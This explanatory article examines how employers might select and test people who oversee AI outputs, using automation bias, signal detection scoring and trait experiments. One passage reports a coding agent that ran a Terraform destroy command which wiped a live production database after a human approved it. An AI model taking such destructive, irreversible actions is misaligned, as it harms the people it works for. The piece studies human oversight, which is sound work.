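# Selecting people to supervise AI outputs: what traits and tests predict good oversight

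## What overseers do and why some people might do it better

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called overseers, to check what an AI system produces or does and to step in when it goes wrong. Doctors do this when they review an AI-written note before signing it, lawyers when they read an AI-drafted brief, and software engineers when they decide whether to let an AI program run commands on their servers. The EU's AI Act calls for competent overseers of high-risk systems, and many organisations appoint them even where no law requires it. Some overseers catch errors that others miss. If this is partly due to lasting differences between people, employers could screen for better overseers before hiring.

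In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for a filing in which an AI tool had invented case citations. The firm's second review also missed the false citations, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The motion contained about 42 inaccuracies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm's compulsory training had told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors.

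Ability, motive and working conditions all differed between the two firms' readers, so the case can't show that Boies Schiller's were sharper. An opponent gains from finding a false citation and so looks for one, while a colleague doing a second review may well assume that the first reader did the job. Sullivan & Cromwell also admitted that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies. Anyone who wants to select overseers has to separate the effects of these three factors.

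### Reviewing, monitoring and approving

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as deliberate work to reduce risk. Overseers monitor for signs of trouble and intervene by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the problem to someone else. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer and milder.

Overseers have to spot errors and correct them, and they can fail at either step alone. Someone who would pass a test of error detection can still let an error through. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London man who was invited to a diabetes screening although he had never had diabetes. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record listed Type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and placed the hospital in "Health City". According to a health service representative, the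 staff member who checked the summary had spotted the mistake, but lost concentration and saved the original version over the corrected one.

In the simplest form of oversight, a person reviews each output before anyone uses it. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom where AI works on more than 200 stories a day and a person checks every one. Checking takes little effort for someone who did the work, but most reviewers didn't, and many lack time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes each to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

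Knowledge of the case can matter more than any general talent for checking. English hospitals and GP surgeries use 27 different AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) relays several accounts of patients noticing errors that a health professional had missed. These accounts come from a small, self-selected group, so they can't establish an error rate, but it makes sense that patients would notice errors, because they were at the consultation and have only one record to read.

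An overseer monitoring a running system watches a stream of activity for failures that may come once a year or never. Pilots monitor autopilots in this way, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. Attention suffers more when the system is very reliable, because the operator comes to underestimate the chance of an error.

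People who review outputs one at a time also have to monitor the system's reliability, since it can deteriorate while they use it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. This was a laboratory task with an unusually abrupt failure, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. A selection test would have to identify in advance the minority who noticed, and show that they noticed because of a lasting characteristic.

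Approving an agent's actions is the newest of these jobs. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, so the overseer judges an action before seeing its effects, some of which are hard to undo. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes an evening in February 2026 when he was using a coding agent with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure using a file that records what already exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind. When the agent began creating a long list of resources that should already have been there, he noticed and stopped it. Later the agent proposed removing the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command, which sounded logical, so he let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an old archive, so the command now applied to his live course platform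 and its two and a half years of student work. Amazon restored the database a day later. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* observes that each decision in the chain was reasonable on its own.

The same man caught one error and missed the next within about an hour. His traits had not changed, but the first error was easy to see in a list on the screen, while the second looked like tidying up.

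*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern under controlled conditions. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, so an overseer's sense of having checked carefully is poor evidence that the output is correct. Experienced developers also take shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

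### Over-reliance, automation bias and complacency

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or altering one that is right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scores people on both, and any fair assessment has to, because an overseer who rejects everything never over-relies and is useless. (Signal detection theory supplies measures that separate the skill of telling good outputs from bad ones from a general readiness to reject.)

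*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams who could consult two AIs, defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where a team started with the right answer and an AI persuaded it to switch. Teams switched in 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right answer, while they missed 3.9% of the chances to take correct help. We can therefore infer little from a figure like 1.7% about reviewers who never form an answer before seeing the AI's.

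Over-reliance also differs from trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as behaviour. Someone can distrust a system and still approve its output because they are tired or want to finish work.

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it is one way people come to over-rely on a tool. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, includes two kinds of error. For example, a tool might mark suspected bleeding on head scans. If it marks nothing and the radiologist therefore overlooks a real bleed, that is an error of omission. If it marks harmless tissue and the radiologist therefore orders treatment, that is an error of commission. The lawyers who passed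 invented citations made errors of commission. Omissions are probably harder to catch in written work, because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that the shortfall must lead to some failure of performance. Applying this definition requires knowing how much checking was warranted, which is rarely obvious. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking a system's work at first, then handing the job over once it was clearly doing well. This may be a sensible use of time if the system errs once in ten thousand outputs, but it's complacency if the system errs once in fifty, and the person may feel the same in both cases.

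The main reference in this field is a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The failure of Sullivan & Cromwell's slogan is consistent with that last finding.

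The review covers automation from before chatbots, and although it found that experts are affected, they may not be affected as badly as novices. Still, the finding means that experience alone is not enough reason to choose someone as an overseer. Other differences between people may also matter, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that personal characteristics, the situation and the automation interact to produce both problems. *AI, Take the Wheel* offers a small recent hint of such differences. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Middling teams struck the best balance, while some strong teams ignored good advice and some weak ones accepted bad advice.

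### What the person brings and what the job supplies

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective. The overseer needs the ability to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk and its remedy (epistemic access), the ability to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and the desire to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Grigorev could have stopped the destroy command and wanted to protect his database, but he lacked epistemic access because he did not know which infrastructure the command would delete.

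Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition. The table sorts the main ones by whether an applicant brings them or an employer controls them. It therefore lists training and exhaustion under the job, although Sterz and colleagues class both as individual factors.

| Condition | What the person brings | What the job supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Sometimes, domain expertise | A control that works, training, time to act |
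| Epistemic access | Domain expertise, conscientiousness, motivation | Outputs a person can understand, training, time, a chance to think before seeing the AI's answer |
| Self-control | Conscientiousness, motivation, resistance to automation bias | Rest, training, a well-designed job |
| Fitting intentions | Conscientiousness, motivation | No conflicting duties, accountability that does not punish overrides |

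Causal power depends almost entirely on the job, so no hiring test can make up for a stop button that does nothing. The other three conditions depend more on the person, but the job still affects them. For example, even a conscientious reviewer will miss things with only 15 seconds per document. The scheme is a philosophical proposal with illustrative factors, and it does not measure how much each factor contributes. It also lists cognitive abilities and the propensity to trust automation as further individual factors worth considering.

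### Three traits and what a test can show

A trait is a difference between people that stays fairly steady over months and years. Tiredness is a state rather than a trait because it can change within a day. Three traits come up most often as possible predictors of good oversight.

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced the usual questionnaire in 1982. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." People who like thinking might check an output even when nobody makes them. One interviewee in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew when the checking had lapsed, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness.

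Propensity to trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation before any experience with a particular system. A typical questionnaire item is whether you usually trust machines until you have a reason not to. State trust is trust in one system at one time, and it changes with experience of that system. An overseer with a low propensity to trust might check outputs more carefully, but might equally reject good work.

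Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, and psychologists measure it with timed tests. In a common task, the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one cell empty, works out the rule for the rows and columns, and picks the missing shape. Overseers plausibly use the same ability to spot flaws in unfamiliar arguments, provided they make the effort to look for them.

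Whether any of this helps an employer depends on correlation, a number that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1, where high scores on one always go with low scores on the other, through 0, where there is no straight-line relationship, to 1, where they rise in perfect step. Suppose five reviewers fill in a need for cognition questionnaire, fill it in again a month later, and then check a batch of AI summaries into which the employer has slipped ten errors. (The figures are invented.)

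| Reviewer | First score | Score a month later | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 6 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 5 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 7 |

Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same people when they take it again. Here only A and B swap places, and the two sittings have a high correlation of 0.9. Validity, in the sense that matters for hiring, is how well the test predicts the outcome measure, the score for performance on the job. The correlation between the first score and the errors caught, called the validity coefficient, is only 0.3. The best checker, C, ranks in the middle on the questionnaire. An employer who hired the two highest scorers, D and E, would get people who catch six errors on average, the same as the average for all five. A true coefficient of 0.3 would bring some gain over hundreds of hires, but in a group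 of five, chance outweighs that gain.

A test can thus be very reliable but have almost no validity. Shoe size, for example, can be measured reliably but doesn't predict who can spot a fabricated citation. A very unreliable test, however, can't be highly valid, because if people's rankings change randomly each time they take it, their scores can't predict how well they will perform.

An employer filling an oversight post therefore has to decide whether to screen applicants for these traits, given how well they predict who catches errors and what else the money could buy. It also needs to know whether the traits last under prolonged AI use. Another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who generated all code with AI, reported that "my coding skills are getting rusty". Skills can decline without the traits changing, but a score taken at hiring stays useful only while the people hired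 keep roughly the same ranking.

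## Measuring how well a person catches AI errors

An employer can't tell whether a questionnaire picks good overseers until it has decided how to score oversight. If it scores reviewers by how many outputs they clear in an hour, the hiring tests that best predict this score will favour people who skim.

The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, rewards indiscriminate rejection. A reviewer who sends back anything slightly odd may well have a lower rate than a colleague who understands the material better.

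### Two reviewers

Psychologists and statisticians developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how people answer yes-or-no questions on unclear evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory for oversight. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects. The over-reliance rate is 1 − H, the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, measures under-reliance and is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects.

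Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each check them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 50 | 40 (H = 0.80) | 30 (H = 0.60) |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 950 | 190 (F = 0.20) | 19 (F = 0.02) |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 2.31 |
| Response bias, c | 0 | 0.90 |

The last two rows come from these formulas:

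d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z (NORM.S.INV in Excel) turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.84 gives about 1. For A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. For B, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.02) is −2.054, so d′ is 2.31 and c is 0.90.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some good work looks odd. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. B's positive c means that B wants a lot of evidence before rejecting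 anything. (These formulas also assume that both groups follow normal curves of equal width, which real data may not.)

A over-relies half as often as B, yet B is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

Any score for oversight, including the percentage of correct decisions, needs to be compared with the score from accepting every output unread. A gets 80% right and B gets 96.1%, but someone who accepts all 1,000 outputs unread gets 95%. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) argues that methods of oversight should likewise beat simple deference to the AI. In its main experiment, people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

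### What each mistake costs

A lets through 10 fewer errors than B but sends back 171 more good outputs, so A is cheaper only if a missed error costs more than 17.1 times as much as a false alarm. The next table sets the cost of a false alarm at one unit and excludes the reviewers' pay.

| Cost of one missed error | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 220 | 79 | 150 |
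| 20 | 390 | 419 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,190 | 2,019 | 5,000 |

If the outputs are product descriptions, where a mistake is only slightly embarrassing, the first row may apply, and A does more harm than having no reviewer. If they are medication lists, the last row is more likely to apply, and the hospital should prefer A.

That holds as long as both reviewers keep their present thresholds. If B started rejecting on weaker evidence, until B also caught 40 of the 50 errors, the model predicts about 68 false alarms, against A's 190. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

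c = ln(R / K) / d′

where R is the number of right outputs for each wrong one (here 19) and K is the cost of a missed error in false alarms. A's threshold is ideal when K is 19, and B's when K is about 2.4. An employer who can get B to adjust should want B whatever the costs are.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Their c fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when an explanation came with it, while d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Knowledge of the subject predicted d′ but had no effect on c.

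Sensitivity (d′) therefore looks more like something a person brings to the job, while the threshold (c) looks more like something the employer can influence through the design of the screen. The evidence is thin because each person judged only 20 puzzles, and c in this experiment measures readiness to see a theme, which may not behave like readiness to reject an AI's work. Until someone tests this on real review jobs, it makes sense to record both numbers and give d′ more weight in hiring.

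A person can also have a high hit rate but very poor sensitivity. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they mostly stuck to it. They rejected the AI's advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, which equals A's hit rate, and 66% of the time when it was right. If these averages were one person's rates, d′ would be only about 0.43 and c about −0.63.

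Papers differ in what they count as a hit, so readers who compare published values of c need to check each paper's definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that oversee other AI, counts rejecting an error as a hit, as this section does, whereas Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit. Switching definitions reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ the same, so B's c of 0.90 would be −0.90 under Berger and colleagues' definition.

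### Rare errors

Many overseers watch systems that rarely fail. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, missing one target and reporting one that wasn't there. Only 34% of participants caught the missed target, while 67% caught the false report. Trust in the system rose among people who overlooked the failures and fell among those who noticed them.

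About 25 people caught the missed target, but each had only one chance, so we can't tell how many would have caught a second one or whether they are good overseers. Eye-tracking gives some evidence that their success wasn't all luck, since people who detected the failures looked at the central feed longer and more often. But they may have looked longer because they had already noticed something.

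In an earlier experiment with 96 people, participants also overlooked targets the automation failed to report about 2.5 times as often as they overlooked its false reports (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*). A test that contains only invented facts and no omissions would therefore overstate how well everyone who takes it catches errors. Detection hardly varied between displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. But each participant watched all three displays at once and spread their attention about equally, so the result doesn't show that people catch rare errors as readily as common ones.

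### How long a test has to be

The simplest way to score an overseer is to slip known errors into a batch of outputs and count how many the person catches. With few errors, chance has a large effect on the count. If someone's true detection rate is p and the test contains n errors, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the true rate) is

√[p(1 − p) / n]

For a person whose true catch rate is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.145 with 10 planted errors and about 0.046 with 100. Scores usually fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this person could plausibly catch from about 4 to 10 of the 10 errors, or from about 61 to 79 of the 100.

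Suppose reviewers A and B have true hit rates of 0.8 and 0.6, a gap that would matter in most jobs. On a test with 10 errors, B would still catch at least as many as A about 22% of the time. With 100 errors, this would happen about once in a thousand tests. Sensitivity (d′) is no easier to estimate. With 10 wrong outputs and 190 right ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.45 for each reviewer, so a test could easily show no difference between them or twice the true difference of 0.62.

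d′ is also hard to estimate for reviewers who make very few false alarms. B rejects only 2% of right outputs, so in a test with 100 right outputs, B has about a 13% chance of making no false alarms. F is then zero, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy is to count half a false alarm instead of none. With B's true hit rate, this would give a d′ of about 2.83 instead of 2.31, because the two expected false alarms happened not to occur.

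A noisy outcome measure also makes every selection test look less predictive than it is. Suppose that overseers' true detection rates average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a questionnaire correlates 0.3 with those rates. An employer who scores each person on 10 errors should expect a correlation of about 0.22, compared with about 0.29 for 100 errors. Some of the weak results in research on overseers' traits may be due to testing people on too few errors.

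However, tests take much longer when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a batch with 100 errors contains 2,000 outputs, and at two minutes each the test takes 67 hours. If half are wrong, 200 outputs are enough and the test takes less than seven hours, which is why experimenters so often use a high error rate. But people who see errors more often have good reason to reject more outputs. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers missing an error and rejecting a correct output equally bad, the best threshold catches 84% of errors in a test where half the outputs are wrong, but only 32% in a job where 5% are wrong. The reviewer is equally sensitive in both, so an employer who expected the test's hit rate on the job would greatly overestimate the share of errors the reviewer would catch.

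An employer can test existing staff by adding a few known errors to their normal work each week and combining the results over several months. The overall error rate should stay close to the real one. The employer should tell staff about the practice but not which items are planted. Someone also has to remove every planted error that a reviewer approves, so that it doesn't cause real harm.

### Planted errors and natural ones

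Planted errors are convenient because the tester knows where they are and can give everyone the same ones. Somebody has to find natural errors, which the AI made by itself, before they can go into a test. Natural errors also tend to occur in harder places. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person working without the AI had disagreed with it. A second person, who also didn't see the AI's answer, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The cases that misled the AI often misled people too. A tester who inserts a wrong date into an easy paragraph will therefore probably see a higher detection rate than people would achieve on the job. The tester should also plant silent errors, which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed.

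*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with planted errors, which tested 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the others that an AI had. To keep the error realistic, they compared it with marking mistakes that ChatGPT-4o makes.

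Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one. Leaving the 5 unchanged would give a gap of 3 points. In the harsh version, the gap averaged about 1.4 points when the existing mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label, compared with about 14% in the raw averages. In the lenient version, the gaps were 1.9 and 1.8 points, and the label made no significant difference.

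"When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers' ratings of the marker's ability statistically accounted for most of the effect in the harsh version, which fits this explanation. But the teachers rated the marker after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

The experiment can't show which teachers are good overseers. Each teacher saw one wrong mark and no right ones, so there is no false-alarm rate or individual d′. A teacher who distrusts every proposed mark would look excellent. The effect of the label was clear among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, and close to zero among the rest. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. Still, the comparisons give employers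 no reason to assume that technology enthusiasts will check its output most carefully.

Reviewers' scores depend on what they believe about the source of the work, so a test should tell them they are checking an AI if that is what the job involves. The test should also include both overly harsh and overly lenient marks, because the same teachers would get different scores on a batch of harsh marks than on a batch of lenient ones.

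### Who supplies the right answer

All of these scores rely on an answer key, which may be wrong when the AI is as good as the person who wrote the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions from specialists in each area as the key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several of those, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found that the original solutions had subtle errors and the AI had been right in every case.

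*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined 152 AI answers that had been marked wrong on three sets of physics problems, and found only four real mistakes. The other 148 were marked wrong because of faulty questions, answer keys or marking. In one case the marking software rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the same quantity as (√6/18)P. The physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by the AI had been marked wrong, so the keys as a whole are much more reliable than these figures suggest. But an oversight test also consists largely of outputs that somebody has marked wrong, so it may have a similar problem.

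A faulty answer key lowers the scores of the best overseers most. Suppose a key lists 50 outputs as wrong, but 10 of them are right. A perfect reviewer accepts those 10, rejects the other 40, and gets a hit rate of 0.8, the same as Reviewer A. A reviewer who shares the key-writer's misconception gets a higher score. Before scoring anyone, the tester should have a second expert recheck both the AI's answer and its reasoning on every item where strong reviewers disagree with the key. This is less of a problem with planted errors, because the tester made them on purpose, although the untouched outputs may contain errors that nobody has found.

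A long AI-written report can be partly right, and a reviewer may correct one paragraph and leave a false claim in the next. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* therefore proposes measuring acceptance piece by piece instead of once for the whole text. To calculate d′ this way, testers have to divide the report into separate claims and decide in advance which are wrong. Fairness is harder to score because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so an employer testing whether overseers catch unfair decisions has to choose a definition before counting hits.

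### Checklists and performance tests

Many organisations never measure how well their overseers catch errors, and instead record that they have trained them and given them a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare that approach with testing the overseers themselves. They write about the EU's AI Act, but employers with no legal duty face the same choice. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had enough training to understand the system's limits, and whether the stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while testers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

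| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester records | Training, instructions, controls | Errors caught and missed, interventions |
| Cost | Low | High, and needs people skilled in running experiments |
| Main weakness | A complete list may sit beside poor detection | Results may not carry over to another job or system |
| When to repeat it | Unclear | Perhaps after each change of system or staff, which adds to the cost |

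Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, for instance by running the test when the checklist gives no clear result. That saves money but would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear pass but the oversight is bad. Sullivan & Cromwell could have met a checklist requirement for training, since it had told its lawyers to verify everything. A better approach would use the checklist for what any supervisor needs, such as a working stop button and enough time, and a performance test wherever a missed error would have serious consequences.

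The checklist is of little use for selection because it can't rank people. Two overseers who completed the same training get the same tick, even if one catches twice as many errors as the other. Only a performance test gives each person a score that a hiring test could predict. An employer that has built a performance test for its staff can also give it to applicants as a work sample.

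## The experiments that tied all three traits to over-reliance

A performance test with enough errors in it can take a working day or more, while a questionnaire takes a few minutes. Employers could save most of that time if questionnaire answers predicted who catches errors. The most direct evidence that they might comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles. They concluded that people give in to AI more readily if they trust it more, enjoy thinking less or have lower fluid intelligence.

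Nave has applied this to hiring, suggesting in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* that companies may want to consider an applicant's tendency to give in to AI. He reasons that someone who only passes on an AI's answers gives the company nothing it couldn't get from the AI directly.

### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Puzzles like this take some effort to solve but little to check.

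In Study 1, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave the right answer on roughly half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time. It behaved normally on any other subject. Shaw said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that participants could talk to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

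People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was faulty. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65% on average), and those who happened to get more faulty puzzles were not significantly less confident.

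Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator. But the experiments recorded people's answers, which don't show how carefully they scrutinized the chatbot's. The faulty chatbot always gave the wrong answer that tempts people who work alone, so someone could work through the puzzle, make the same mistake and agree with the chatbot.

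A rough calculation suggests that this happened often. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was faulty. If the chatbot made no difference when nobody consulted it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did (14.3 / 0.528). So in 100 consultations of the faulty chatbot, people followed its advice about 80 times but lost a net of only about 27 right answers. In most of the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway. All 80 count as over-reliance, but reviewers who can't recognize an error need different help from those who don't check for one.

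### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The other two experiments tested the effects of time pressure and of pay combined with feedback. In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, imposed on 228 of the participants, cut accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. In Study 3, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither pay nor feedback.

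The last column of the next table gives the sensitivity (d′) that follows from each group's average rates, with overrides counted as rejections.

| Group | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
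| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Without pay and feedback, people who asked for advice could barely tell good advice from bad. Those under a time limit followed faulty advice slightly more often than correct advice, though the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance. People are probably better at checking than these figures suggest, because those who could solve a puzzle had less reason to ask for help.

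The last row shows that pay and feedback raised sensitivity a great deal, which complicates the suggestion from Benk and Miller's word-set experiment that sensitivity is mainly something a person brings to the job. The increase probably came in part from people trying harder, because accuracy on the unaided puzzle also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Participants got either both pay and feedback or neither, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. This matters to employers, who already pay overseers but can rarely tell them straight away whether each decision was right.

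### How the traits predicted behaviour

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their need for cognition, then took a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence. Shaw and Nave report the results as odds ratios per standard deviation. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average score and a score higher than 84% of people get.

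In Study 1, the odds ratio for trust and consulting the chatbot was 1.64. If a person with average trust would consult it on half of the puzzles, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher would have odds of 1.64 to 1, or a 62% chance, of consulting it on a given puzzle. A ratio of 1 means that the trait makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that people who score higher on the trait show the behavior less.

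| What the trait predicted | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: consulting the chatbot | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70* |
| Study 1: being right when the AI was faulty | 0.36 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Study 1: following faulty advice once consulted | 3.47 | 0.74* | 0.23 |
| Study 2: following any advice once consulted | 2.51 | 0.84* | 1.09* |
| All studies: gap between accuracy with correct and faulty AI | 2.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
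| All studies: following faulty advice instead of correcting it | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

\* Not statistically significant. The Study 2 figures are conversions of the published coefficients.

Trust is the only trait that predicted behaviour in every row of the table. People who trusted AI more consulted it more often and then followed its advice more often. In Study 2, they followed both right and wrong advice more often, so trust seems to reflect response bias (c) more than poor sensitivity.

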